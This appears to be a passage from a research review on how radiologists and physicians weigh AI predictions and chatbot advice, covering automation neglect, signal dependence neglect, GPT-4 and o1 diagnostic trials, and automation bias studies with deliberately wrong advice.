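3. Since b is less than 1, u is greater than bu. So x + u is even further to the right, and the Bayesian orders the follow-up as well.
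4. If the prediction leads her to drop a follow-up, the same steps work in reverse. If it leaves her decision unchanged, she does exactly as well as she would have done without it.

The full evidence therefore supports every change she makes. She may be unlucky with a particular patient, but over many patients the AI cannot make her decisions worse. She loses only by failing to make some of the changes that the evidence supports. Suppose her initial estimate is 20%, she orders follow-ups above 40%, and she gives the AI half its proper weight. A prediction that should raise her estimate to 50% raises it to only 33%, so she misses a follow-up she should have ordered, as she would have without the AI.

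The guarantee fails if she makes a second mistake. If she has automation bias (b above 1), she can overshoot the Bayesian and cross a threshold that he would not. She can also go wrong if d differs from 1. A doctor with d = 0.88 who starts at 10% drifts up to about 13% even when the AI's prediction is uninformative, and this could take her over a low threshold. Since 0.88 is the estimate for the two main findings, this drift could account for a little of the harm, but it is unlikely to account for most of it. When the researchers pooled all the findings with AI predictions, d was slightly above 1, and signal dependence neglect still explained the data best.

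With signal dependence neglect, the guarantee fails at step 2. A doctor who makes this mistake moves her estimate by a fraction of v, the change the AI's prediction would justify if she had not already looked at the X-ray, instead of a fraction of u. u and v can have opposite signs, as in the earlier example of a 30% prediction that should lower a doctor's estimate but raises it. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when a Bayesian would have lowered them.

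Agarwal and colleagues considered an alternative explanation, that radiologists raise their estimates in response to the AI but are reluctant to lower them, perhaps because they fear liability for a missed disease. Radiologists who behaved this way would also be misled when the AI predicted intermediate probabilities, but they would not benefit when it predicted a very low probability of disease. The radiologists in the study did improve in those low-probability cases, by lowering their estimates.

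### Three kinds of case

The theory also predicts which readings the AI should improve. The researchers estimated u and v for each unassisted reading. In 25.1% of readings, ignoring the overlap would move the radiologist in the right direction and no further than a Bayesian would move, so the AI should help. In 52.4%, it would move her in the right direction but too far, so the AI might help or hurt. In the remaining 22.5%, it would move her in the wrong direction, so the AI should hurt.

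The table shows how AI predictions changed the distance from the panel's verdict, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements. It compares the real radiologists with three simulated ones. The last row is an average of the three groups, weighted by their share of cases.

| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, she moves | Share of cases | Real radiologists | Both mistakes | Neglect only | Bayesian |
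|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −14.3 | −20.8 |
| The right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −6.0 | −8.5 |
| Weighted average | 100% | +0.2 | +0.1 | −5.4 | −7.7 |

The real radiologists improved in the groups where the theory predicts improvement and got worse where it predicts harm. Only the simulated radiologist who made both mistakes, neglecting the AI and neglecting signal dependence, followed the same pattern. The one who only neglected the AI improved in every group, and her average gain was about 70% of the Bayesian's. By these figures, signal dependence neglect accounts for most of the lost benefit. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could even backfire, because those who already adjust in the wrong direction would adjust further.

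The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The simulation with both mistakes predicts an improvement of 1.8 points in the first group, but the actual improvement was 9.5. Chance may explain some of the difference, because the researchers sorted the cases partly by the radiologist's unassisted reading. An unusually bad reading is likely to land in the first group, and the next reading would probably be better even without AI. The simulated Bayesian's gain of 7.7 points probably overstates how much the AI could help, because part of the gain comes from correcting the radiologist's own estimates based on how often her stated probabilities turn out to be right.

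### How large is the neglect?

To choose between explanations, Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the log-odds formula to the 11,420 assessments from the second and third designs. Each version is based on a different assumption about what a radiologist takes into account when judging the AI's evidence.

| What the radiologist takes into account | b (weight on the AI) | d (weight on her own reading) | Misfit (lower is better) |
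|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap between her reading and the AI's | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Overlap across all the patient's findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The first version fits much better than the other two, which statistical tests rejected in its favour. This is the main evidence for signal dependence neglect. In all three versions, b is well below d, which is the evidence for automation neglect.

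Under the selected estimates, the doctor from the earlier example, who starts at 20% and sees a flag with a likelihood ratio of 9, ends at 34%. She treats the flag as if its likelihood ratio were about 1.8 (b = 0.26) and shifts her own reading slightly toward even odds (d = 0.88). If the flag were independent of her reading, the right answer would be 69%, and hers would be far too low. If both rested on the same shadow, so that the flag's real likelihood ratio was 2, the right answer would be 33%, and her two mistakes, underweighting the flag and ignoring the overlap, would almost cancel out. In that case, if she learned to give the flag its full weight but still ignored the overlap, she would end up near 70%, much further from the right answer.

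The estimate of b depends on some technical choices. When Agarwal and colleagues used a different estimation method, the weights in the selected version stayed the same, but the 0.53 in the third version fell to about zero. So we know little about what the weight would be if radiologists did account for the overlap.

A more serious concern is that the main estimates take the radiologist's unassisted probability at face value as the measure of her own evidence. The radiologists' stated probabilities averaged 23%, but the panel found the abnormality in only about 15% of cases, so their numbers tended to be too high. In a robustness check, the researchers replaced each unassisted probability with the share of cases given that probability in which the panel found the abnormality. For example, if the panel found the abnormality in 25% of the cases a radiologist rated at 40%, her 40% would count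 as 25%. This changed the estimates to b = 0.60 and d = 0.64.

Agarwal and colleagues regard their conclusions as robust to this change, and b, the weight on the AI, is still the smaller of the two. But the difference is now slight. On these estimates a radiologist discounts the AI by 40% and her own reading by 36%, which is closer to general caution about evidence than to neglect of AI in particular. The two analyses address different questions, since the first starts from what the radiologist said and the second from how informative her reading was. Both support signal dependence neglect, because the version of the model that ignores overlap fits best in each. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that radiologists gave the AI less than full weight, but weaker evidence that they gave it much less weight than their own reading.

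The researchers planned the comparison of accuracy with and without AI before they saw the data, but they didn't preregister any of this modelling, so they had more freedom in choosing which versions of the formula to compare and how to test them against each other. The estimates also don't show why the radiologists ignored the overlap, because a radiologist who believes that the AI notices quite different things from her will behave exactly like one who has never thought about the overlap.

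### Who gained from the AI?

On average, the radiologists did not improve with the AI predictions, but 48% of them did. If a hospital could identify these radiologists in advance, it could give the predictions only to them. However, Agarwal and colleagues report that neither a radiologist's experience nor her accuracy without AI reliably predicts how much she will gain.

The finding about accuracy is surprising, because a weak reader has more to learn from a good AI. It is also easy to get wrong. A radiologist who has a bad day when reading without AI will look like a weak reader, and her next readings will probably be better with or without help. If a researcher uses the same readings to measure both skill and improvement, the AI will seem to help weak readers most, even if it has no effect. An analysis of 140 of the radiologists avoided this problem by measuring skill on one set of patients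 and improvement on another, and it found no consistent relation between the two.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the question with all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, calibration. He measures it by how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches her accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% sure of her answers on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points. The idea is that people who know how good they are can better judge when to accept advice. In an earlier experiment that Martin co-authored, online participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Among participants of equal ability, the better calibrated gained more from AI.

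The radiologists showed a similar pattern. Martin counted a probability above 50% as a yes and scored the answers on 15 findings, most of them rare. By this measure the radiologists were right 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it, a slightly more favourable result than for the two broad findings. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 percentage points more from the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more.

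Calibration alone did not predict how much radiologists gained from AI (p = 0.96). Martin's estimates imply that accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated, so the two associations cancel out unless an analysis includes both traits. A hospital that selected radiologists for calibration alone would end up with many who were already accurate and had less to gain.

The calibration result is also fragile. It is not statistically significant in the first design alone, in the readings with clinical history, in a subsample of 140 radiologists, or under another common measure of calibration. Martin does not treat the subsample as a verified match for the group in the earlier analysis. He did not preregister the analysis, and he reports associations, so the result does not show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use the AI.

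## Why did GPT-4 alone outscore physicians who could use it?

The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had the AI's predictions on screen, whereas a physician with a chatbot has to ask for its advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early randomised trial, tested whether access to GPT-4 helped 50 physicians diagnose written cases. Those with access scored about the same as those without, and GPT-4 alone scored well above both groups. The usual explanation is that the physicians ignored good advice, but the results are also consistent with several other explanations.

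### Fifty physicians and six cases

The trial ran in late 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. The participants were 26 attending physicians and 24 residents, who are still in training. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. Each participant had one hour to work through up to six vignettes.

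The vignettes came from a set of 105 cases, based on real patients, that researchers have used since the 1990s. Nobody had published the cases, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024) describes one case that the researchers released as an example. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of cholesterol break off from an artery wall and block smaller vessels.

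For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Median score | Difference from physicians without GPT-4 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 74% | |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
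| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 16 points (2 to 30) |

The differences don't exactly match the gaps between the medians because they come from a statistical model that allows for variation between cases and between participants. Both confidence intervals, the ranges of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, are wide. Access to GPT-4 could have slightly lowered the physicians' scores or raised them by as much as 8 points, half the estimated lead of GPT-4 alone.

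GPT-4's score is less certain than the physicians' scores because it comes from three runs of the same six cases, or 18 answers. Repeating a case shows how much the model's answers vary, but not how well it would do on a different case, and these six might happen to suit it. The 16-point lead is also over the physicians without GPT-4, whereas the relevant comparison for automation neglect is with the physicians who had it. Subtracting one estimate from the other puts that gap at about 14 points, which is unlikely to be more precise than the 16-point figure.

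### How the physicians lost points

A physician could score poorly in this trial even if she accepted the right diagnosis from GPT-4. The final diagnosis was worth at most 2 points per case, while the findings for and against three candidate diagnoses were worth up to 12. If she named the right disease but left out all the findings against her candidates, she would lose 6 points, three times the value of the diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 typically spent just under nine minutes on a case, including typing their answers, while a language model can fill in such a form completely in seconds.

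The researchers also wrote the prompt for the runs without a physician. They refined it using established principles of prompt design and gave the model each vignette together with the questions. GPT-4 scored 92% with this prompt. The physicians received no training in prompting, and one who typed a hasty question might have received a worse answer.

The trial measured the accuracy of the final diagnosis separately. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4 as without it (confidence interval 0.7 to 2.8). When Goh and colleagues counted partly correct diagnoses as correct, the ratio was 1.9 (0.9 to 4.0). Both intervals are consistent with no effect and with a large one. GPT-4 may have helped physicians find the right disease without much improving their answers on the rest of the form, but the trial was too small to tell.

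The physicians could have raised their scores on these cases by pasting the vignette and questions into GPT-4 and copying out its reply, but most evidently did not. Still, a gap in total score can come from incomplete written answers as well as from refusing to believe GPT-4.

### Not asking, not seeing and rejecting

Two of the trial's researchers read the physicians' chat logs and emphasised different failures. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told the New York Times that the doctors "didn't listen to AI" when it disagreed with them. Jonathan Chen, a physician and computer scientist at Stanford, noticed that many had treated the chatbot like a search engine, typing narrow questions such as whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer, and that only a fraction of the doctors realised they could paste in the whole case.

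Rodman describes physicians rejecting the AI's advice, while Chen describes them failing to ask for it. A physician might also ask properly but miss the good answer. Suppose three physicians all wrongly attribute the 76-year-old's pain to a blood clot. The first asks only whether heparin, the blood thinner he received, can cause leg pain, so she learns nothing about his case as a whole. The second pastes in the full history, but skims the long reply for anything about clots and misses the line about cholesterol. The third reads that line, thinks cholesterol an unlikely cause and keeps her diagnosis. All three get the same score, but only the third has given the AI's advice too little weight.

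The remedies also differ. Training in how to question GPT-4, or a system that submits the case automatically, could help the physician who asked about heparin. A shorter reply might be enough for the one who skimmed. None of these would be much help to the one who read the suggestion and dismissed it.

Researchers can use chat logs to distinguish some of these failures. The physician's messages show how much of the case she entered, and the replies show whether the chatbot ever suggested the right diagnosis. If it did and her final answer left that diagnosis out, she either missed it or rejected it. Researchers can't always tell which from the log, but if she argued against the suggestion in a follow-up question, that would be strong evidence that she had read it. For the rest, they would have to ask her after each case what the chatbot had suggested and why she disagreed. They would also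 need her diagnosis from before she opened the chatbot.

In a later analysis, *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) sorted the logs by how much of the vignette a physician had entered. The logs covered 95 cases from the diagnostic trial and 158 from a second trial on patient management. Physicians most often pasted in the whole vignette or typed only short queries. Others pasted selected parts or wrote their own summary.

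Siden and colleagues found that no approach to querying GPT-4 did better than the others, although they had expected physicians who entered more of the case to score higher. If failing to ask were the main reason for the physicians' low scores, those who pasted in the whole case should have come closer to GPT-4's own score. This counts against Chen's explanation, but physicians chose their own approach, which weakens the evidence. In interviews, some said they typed short queries when they already had a clear idea of the answer. If physicians pasted in the whole case mainly when they were stuck, pasting could have helped them a great deal and still only brought them level with colleagues who needed less help.

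Siden and colleagues also analyzed only the physicians' side of the conversation. They did not examine whether the chatbot's replies were accurate or how much they contained, so the comparison can't distinguish physicians who never saw a good answer from those who saw one and rejected it. Rodman's account of the logs remains the most direct evidence of rejection, but it is an impression he gave a reporter, with no count of how often rejection happened.

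Interviews make it plausible that physicians rejected some of GPT-4's useful suggestions. In *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 physicians who had just used GPT-4 on three mock cases. The physicians described themselves as filters, using their own knowledge and experience to decide which parts of the output were relevant. Their trust in it depended on what they already knew about the subject. This is a sensible way to catch a chatbot's mistakes, but a physician who accepts only what she can confirm from memory will tend to reject the suggestions she most needs, because she wouldn't have thought of them herself.

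According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab gave worse results than a Google search when volunteers used them, because of how the volunteers prompted them. This problem is probably smaller for physicians, who have a better idea of which details to include in a question.

### When the advice was on the screen

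In another experiment, reported in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, along with a tracing of the heart's electrical activity (an ECG). The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions. After each of the first two answers, they saw a reply the researchers had prepared with GPT-4, without having to ask for it. After each of the other two, they could question GPT-4 themselves. Each time, they could then change their answer.

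Many physicians changed their answers when they could use GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among the random half whose patient was a white man, and from 63% to 80% among those whose patient was a Black woman. Much of the gain came from the first question, about how urgently to treat the patient. Only 12% of physicians had initially chosen the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. The rest had all chosen to do too little.

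Many of these physicians changed their answers after reading GPT-4's, even though they had already committed to them, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to listen to AI. They may still have given the advice too little weight, since they got 20% to 35% of the questions wrong after seeing it. How many of those errors came from rejecting good advice depends on how often the advice was right.

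The experiment covered only one patient with one complaint. It also had no comparison group that answered a second time without GPT-4's advice, so some physicians may have corrected themselves just because they looked again. GPT-4 had an advantage too, because it could not read images at the time and the researchers described the ECG to it in words, including a subtle abnormality that some physicians had missed. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered, since the patient's risk score falls in the same category with or without the abnormality. But a physician who had missed it and then read about it in GPT-4's reply would have had good reason to change her answer whether or not she trusted AI.

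### Better results on treatment decisions

GPT-4 did help physicians in a larger trial on management, which covers decisions about tests and treatment once a problem is known. Stanford Medicine (2025) calls management the "squishier side of medicine", because several courses of action may be reasonable for the same patient. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 on five cases adapted from real patients. In one case, a 72-year-old developed an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery, and the physicians had to decide which tests to order, whether to give blood thinners and how to monitor the patient after discharge. They received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers.

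Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it. Adjusted for differences between cases and participants, the gain was 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it. The scores look low because the marking scheme listed every point the experts thought reasonable, and no one was expected to make them all.

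The marking scheme also did not penalise wrong answers, which favours longer responses. Scores rose by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gain from GPT-4 fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment may go too far, because a physician who learns something useful from GPT-4 and writes it down will also produce a longer answer. The true benefit to physicians' reasoning probably lies between the adjusted and unadjusted figures. A single reviewer, who did not know which group had written each answer, judged that severe harm was possible in 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it, so the extra points do not seem to have brought an increase in dangerous advice.

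### Why the two trials differed

The trials may have differed less than their headline results. The estimated gain was 2 points in one and 6.5 in the other. Based on the two confidence intervals, the 4.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.6, so chance could easily account for it. The management trial had nearly twice as many physicians, which alone made it more likely to detect a modest benefit.

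The gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians who used it differed more, at about 14 points in the diagnostic trial and 1 point in the management trial. This is partly because GPT-4 had a smaller lead over unassisted physicians on management, an estimated 7.3 points compared with 16 on diagnosis. The estimates here are also imprecise. The interval for GPT-4's lead over the physicians who used it on management runs from −7.2 to 9.0 points, so those physicians may still have scored well below GPT-4 alone.

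If the difference is real, the kind of task may explain it. A physician planning treatment can take a point from GPT-4, such as a test she had forgotten, and add it to her plan without giving anything up. In the diagnostic trial, a physician had room for only three possible diagnoses and one final answer, so accepting GPT-4's idea could mean abandoning her own. There is some support for this in the management trial, which included a few diagnostic questions, such as what might explain a lung nodule found by accident. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 12.1 points higher on them (3.1 to 21.0), so GPT-4 could help with diagnosis when physicians were free to add to a list.

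Extra time explains little of the gain from GPT-4 on management cases. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it, whereas in the diagnostic trial they were, if anything, faster. The chatbot may have led them to stop and think, but the gain was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for time.

The physicians whom Siden and colleagues interviewed generally disliked GPT-4's output on management, so a more favourable opinion of the advice is an unlikely explanation. They found the output too broad, or insensitive to the particular patient and hospital, and said they relied more on their own experience. The interviews included only one management case, but they suggest that physicians can benefit from a chatbot even when they don't much like its answers.

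Matching GPT-4 also doesn't prove that the physicians gave it the right weight. They could have averaged 43.0% while dropping many of its useful suggestions and replacing them with good ideas of their own.

### From GPT-4 to o1

Both trials tested a model that OpenAI released in 2023. A study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues (2026) compared physicians with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024 that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Newer models have since overtaken it too. Narang (2026) explains in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that the researchers used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and two attending physicians each gave a diagnosis at three stages of the patient's visit. Two other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the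 model.

Mint's *AI is now outperforming human doctors in the emergency room diagnoses* gives the share of patients for whom each named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | One physician | The other physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

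The results answer one objection to the GPT-4 trial. Clinicians had selected and tidied that trial's vignettes, which might have made the model look better than it would in a hospital, but o1 worked from unedited records. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing, but the model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

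o1's lead over the physicians was largest when there was least information. At triage, it was right about nine more patients than the better physician, and by admission the difference was two patients out of 76. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd's critique of the study, points out that the gap at admission is no longer statistically significant. The model also worked only from text, much of which doctors and nurses had written after examining the patient.

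The advantage of o1 over physicians was far greater in another part of the study, where graders scored how well an answer explained the diagnostic reasoning and the next steps. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that o1 received a perfect score on 98% of cases and attending physicians on 35%. These cases were different from the emergency ones, so the two comparisons are not strictly parallel. Still, o1 led by 63 percentage points on explanation and by 12 to 17 on diagnosis at triage, which makes it more likely that much of GPT-4's earlier lead over physicians came from the completeness of its answers.

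The management comparison appears to show the largest gap. Mint reports a median of 89% for o1 on five cases, compared with 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using conventional resources. The two physician figures match the medians in the 2025 management trial, whose physicians took part before o1 existed. According to the critique, different graders marked the physicians' answers and o1's, so part of the gap may come from the marking. The 48-point gap between o1 and the physicians with GPT-4 also does not measure automation neglect, because the physicians never saw o1's answers and so could not discount them.

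The gap does suggest that physicians could now lose more by neglecting AI. A physician who ignored GPT-4 on the management cases gave up about 7 points on average. If o1's score is even roughly right, a physician who ignored a model of that quality would give up several times as many. To find out how much of the benefit she would get, researchers have to give physicians the newer model and observe what they do with it. "That does not mean that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care," Rodman, who also worked on the *Science* study, told Narang.

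Rodman thinks the most obvious use of AI is to catch errors before they happen. Software would monitor for signs that a doctor is making a mistake and offer a second opinion, so the doctor would no longer have to know what to ask. Everett and colleagues have tested another design, which builds GPT-4 into the physician's workflow. With either design, the doctor could still overlook the advice or decide that she knows better.

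## Do clinicians reject right AI advice more often than they accept wrong advice?

When researchers deliberately give doctors wrong advice, many accept it, including experienced specialists. In these experiments, clinicians generally accept wrong advice at a higher rate than they reject right advice.

Clinicians can reject right advice more often than they accept wrong advice even if they accept a larger share of the wrong advice, because an accurate AI gives much more right advice than wrong. Suppose a doctor rejects 20% of an AI's right answers and accepts 60% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, she rejects right advice 18 times and accepts wrong advice 6 times. If it is right in only 60, she rejects right advice 12 times and accepts wrong advice 24 times.

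### When the advice is wrong

The most striking evidence of over-reliance comes from breast imaging. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but no such system existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

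When the AI's suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms and the most experienced for 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, so even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

Some of this may be a response to advice in general. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the label had no significant effect on their diagnostic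 accuracy.

Individuals differed widely. Among the radiologists, 28% erred on both cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% erred on both and 17% got both right. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted who would always follow wrong advice.

Neither experiment shows how the participants would have done without advice, so some of their errors may have had nothing to do with it. Jabbour and colleagues included a no-advice baseline in a randomised study that Bokov, Panin and colleagues cite in *AI Consilium* (2026) as evidence of over-reliance. Jabbour's team recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states and asked them to judge, from vignettes, how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. The clinicians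 saw two vignettes without AI and six with it. Three of those six came with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had systematically biased.

The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and fell by 11.3 points with the biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the model's predictions, based on the chest X-ray. These could have helped them notice that something was wrong, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the biased model. The 2.3-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

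Wrong AI advice can also mislead physicians who have been trained to evaluate it critically and can choose whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six vignettes and could look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians averaged 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

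Other evidence of over-reliance is harder to interpret. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, saw an LLM's answer and then made a second diagnosis. When the LLM's answer was biased, the second diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse, and showing physicians the model's reasoning did not help. But physicians who kept their diagnosis after a bad suggestion may have rejected the suggestion. Physicians also tended to rate the biased answers neutrally or negatively, which suggests that many noticed a problem.

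### How often the researchers planted errors

Researchers who study wrong advice add enough of it to measure its effect. The advice was wrong for 30% of the main set of mammograms and 25% of the chest X-rays. In the other two experiments, clinicians exposed to bad advice received biased or deliberately flawed output on half of their AI-assisted vignettes. An accurate AI would be wrong much less often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the mammography study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against generalising its figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

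An AI's error rate can determine whether it seems to help or harm. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw no explanations gained 2.9 points on vignettes with advice from the unbiased model and lost 11.3 on an equal number with advice from the biased model, for an average loss of about 4 points. If the biased model had advised on only one vignette in ten, and the clinicians had reacted the same way, they would have gained about 1.5 points on average.

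The same experiments also contain evidence of under-reliance. The mammography readers chose the wrong category for about a fifth of the images even when the right one was on the screen. Let r be the readers' error rate after right advice, and w their error rate after wrong advice. If the AI is right in a fraction A of cases, the two kinds of error are equally frequent when A × r = (1 − A) × w, which gives A = w / (w + r). Above that accuracy, readers make more errors after right advice than after wrong.

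| Readers | Wrong after right advice (r) | Wrong after wrong advice (w) | AI accuracy at which the two are equally frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, least experienced | 20.3% | 80.2% | 80% |
| Mammography, moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% | 80% |
| Mammography, most experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% | 75% |
| Chest X-rays, radiologists | 9.5% | 49.6% | 84% |
| Chest X-rays, other physicians | 24.7% | 62.2% | 72% |
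| Vignettes, AI-trained physicians | 9.5% | 38.3% | 80% |

Some of these figures are estimates. The chest X-ray figures are calculated from the shares of physicians who got neither, one or both of the wrong-advice cases right, and from the reported differences in accuracy, which are treated as percentage points. The 38.3% figure assumes that physicians who saw flawed recommendations did as well as the others on the three vignettes without errors.

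With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the most experienced mammography readers would make about 16 errors after right advice and 5 after wrong advice for every 100 images they read. This comparison somewhat overstates over-reliance, because readers would have made some of the errors after wrong advice without the AI. The figures for the AI-trained physicians instead overstate how often they rejected right advice, because some who failed to use a right recommendation had never looked at it.

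A bigger problem is that r and w may change as AI improves. A radiologist who learns that the AI is almost never wrong has less reason to check it. If she came to reject only 5% of its right answers (r) and accept 90% of its wrong ones (w), she would reject right advice more often than she accepted wrong advice only if the AI's accuracy exceeded about 95%. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. A real AI may tend to fail on difficult images, where the radiologist is also unsure.

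### Counting both errors in the same people

It is better to observe both errors with an AI that makes its own mistakes, and to record what people thought before they saw its answer. Few studies report everything needed for this, but several report nearly all of it.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and accepted wrong advice in 15.3%, so under-reliance was the more frequent error. But when given wrong advice, they accepted it 61% of the time, whereas they rejected only 28% of the right advice.

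The experiment also compared different ways of presenting the advice. With one, participants followed 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the right advice but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice. They were more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Under-reliance fell from about 24% of all trials to 17%, and over-reliance rose from 14% to 16%. This reduced mistakes overall because the AI was right three times out of four, but it would have increased them if the AI had usually been wrong.

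The share of errors that physicians correct after seeing AI advice can easily mislead as a measure of neglect. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, an LLM-based system that searches the medical literature before giving a diagnosis. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult cases of rare hormonal disease on their own, then reviewed PULSE's output and diagnosed them again. They corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses, depending on the physician. The errors that remained, more than half, were not necessarily due to neglect, because PULSE was right in only 57.3% of the cases and following it could not correct an error when it was wrong too.

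Huang and colleagues do not report how often PULSE was right in the cases that physicians first got wrong, but their other results allow a rough estimate. The average physician first got about 54 diagnoses wrong and corrected 19 to 25 of them. PULSE was right in 47 cases, and physicians ended up with the right answer in 37 to 43 of those, so each left 4 to 10 correct suggestions unused. If nearly all the corrections came from PULSE, and the unused suggestions were for cases that the physician first got wrong, PULSE was right in about 23 to 35 of the 54 cases (43% to 65%). The average physician therefore accepted roughly 65% to 85% of PULSE's correct suggestions in those cases.

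The physicians also abandoned some right answers. The most accurate of the five began with 38 right diagnoses and 44 wrong ones. Even at the lowest correction rate in the group, she would have corrected 16 errors and finished with 54 right diagnoses. But nobody finished with more than 46, so she must have abandoned at least eight right diagnoses. Huang and colleagues describe such reversals as rare, but on these figures they were about as common for her as unused right suggestions were in the group. That is plausible, since the AI was wrong in 43% of cases. All five physicians still did better after reviewing PULSE's output than before.

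A larger study, *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also looked at rare diseases but included many patients who did not have one. It tested a system of the same name that combines the answers of several LLMs. Twenty-three physicians from ten hospitals worked on 1,287 cases, of which 371 involved a rare disease. At the screening stage, they used the patient's history and physical examination to decide whether a rare disease was likely enough to investigate. They gave their own assessment first and could revise it after seeing the system's.

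With this help, the physicians corrected 49.8% of their screening errors and changed 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. Chen and colleagues compare these rates to show that the system did more good than harm. The comparison does not show which reliance error was more common, because a corrected error is a success. Answering that question requires comparing how often the physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one with how often they rejected a right suggestion.

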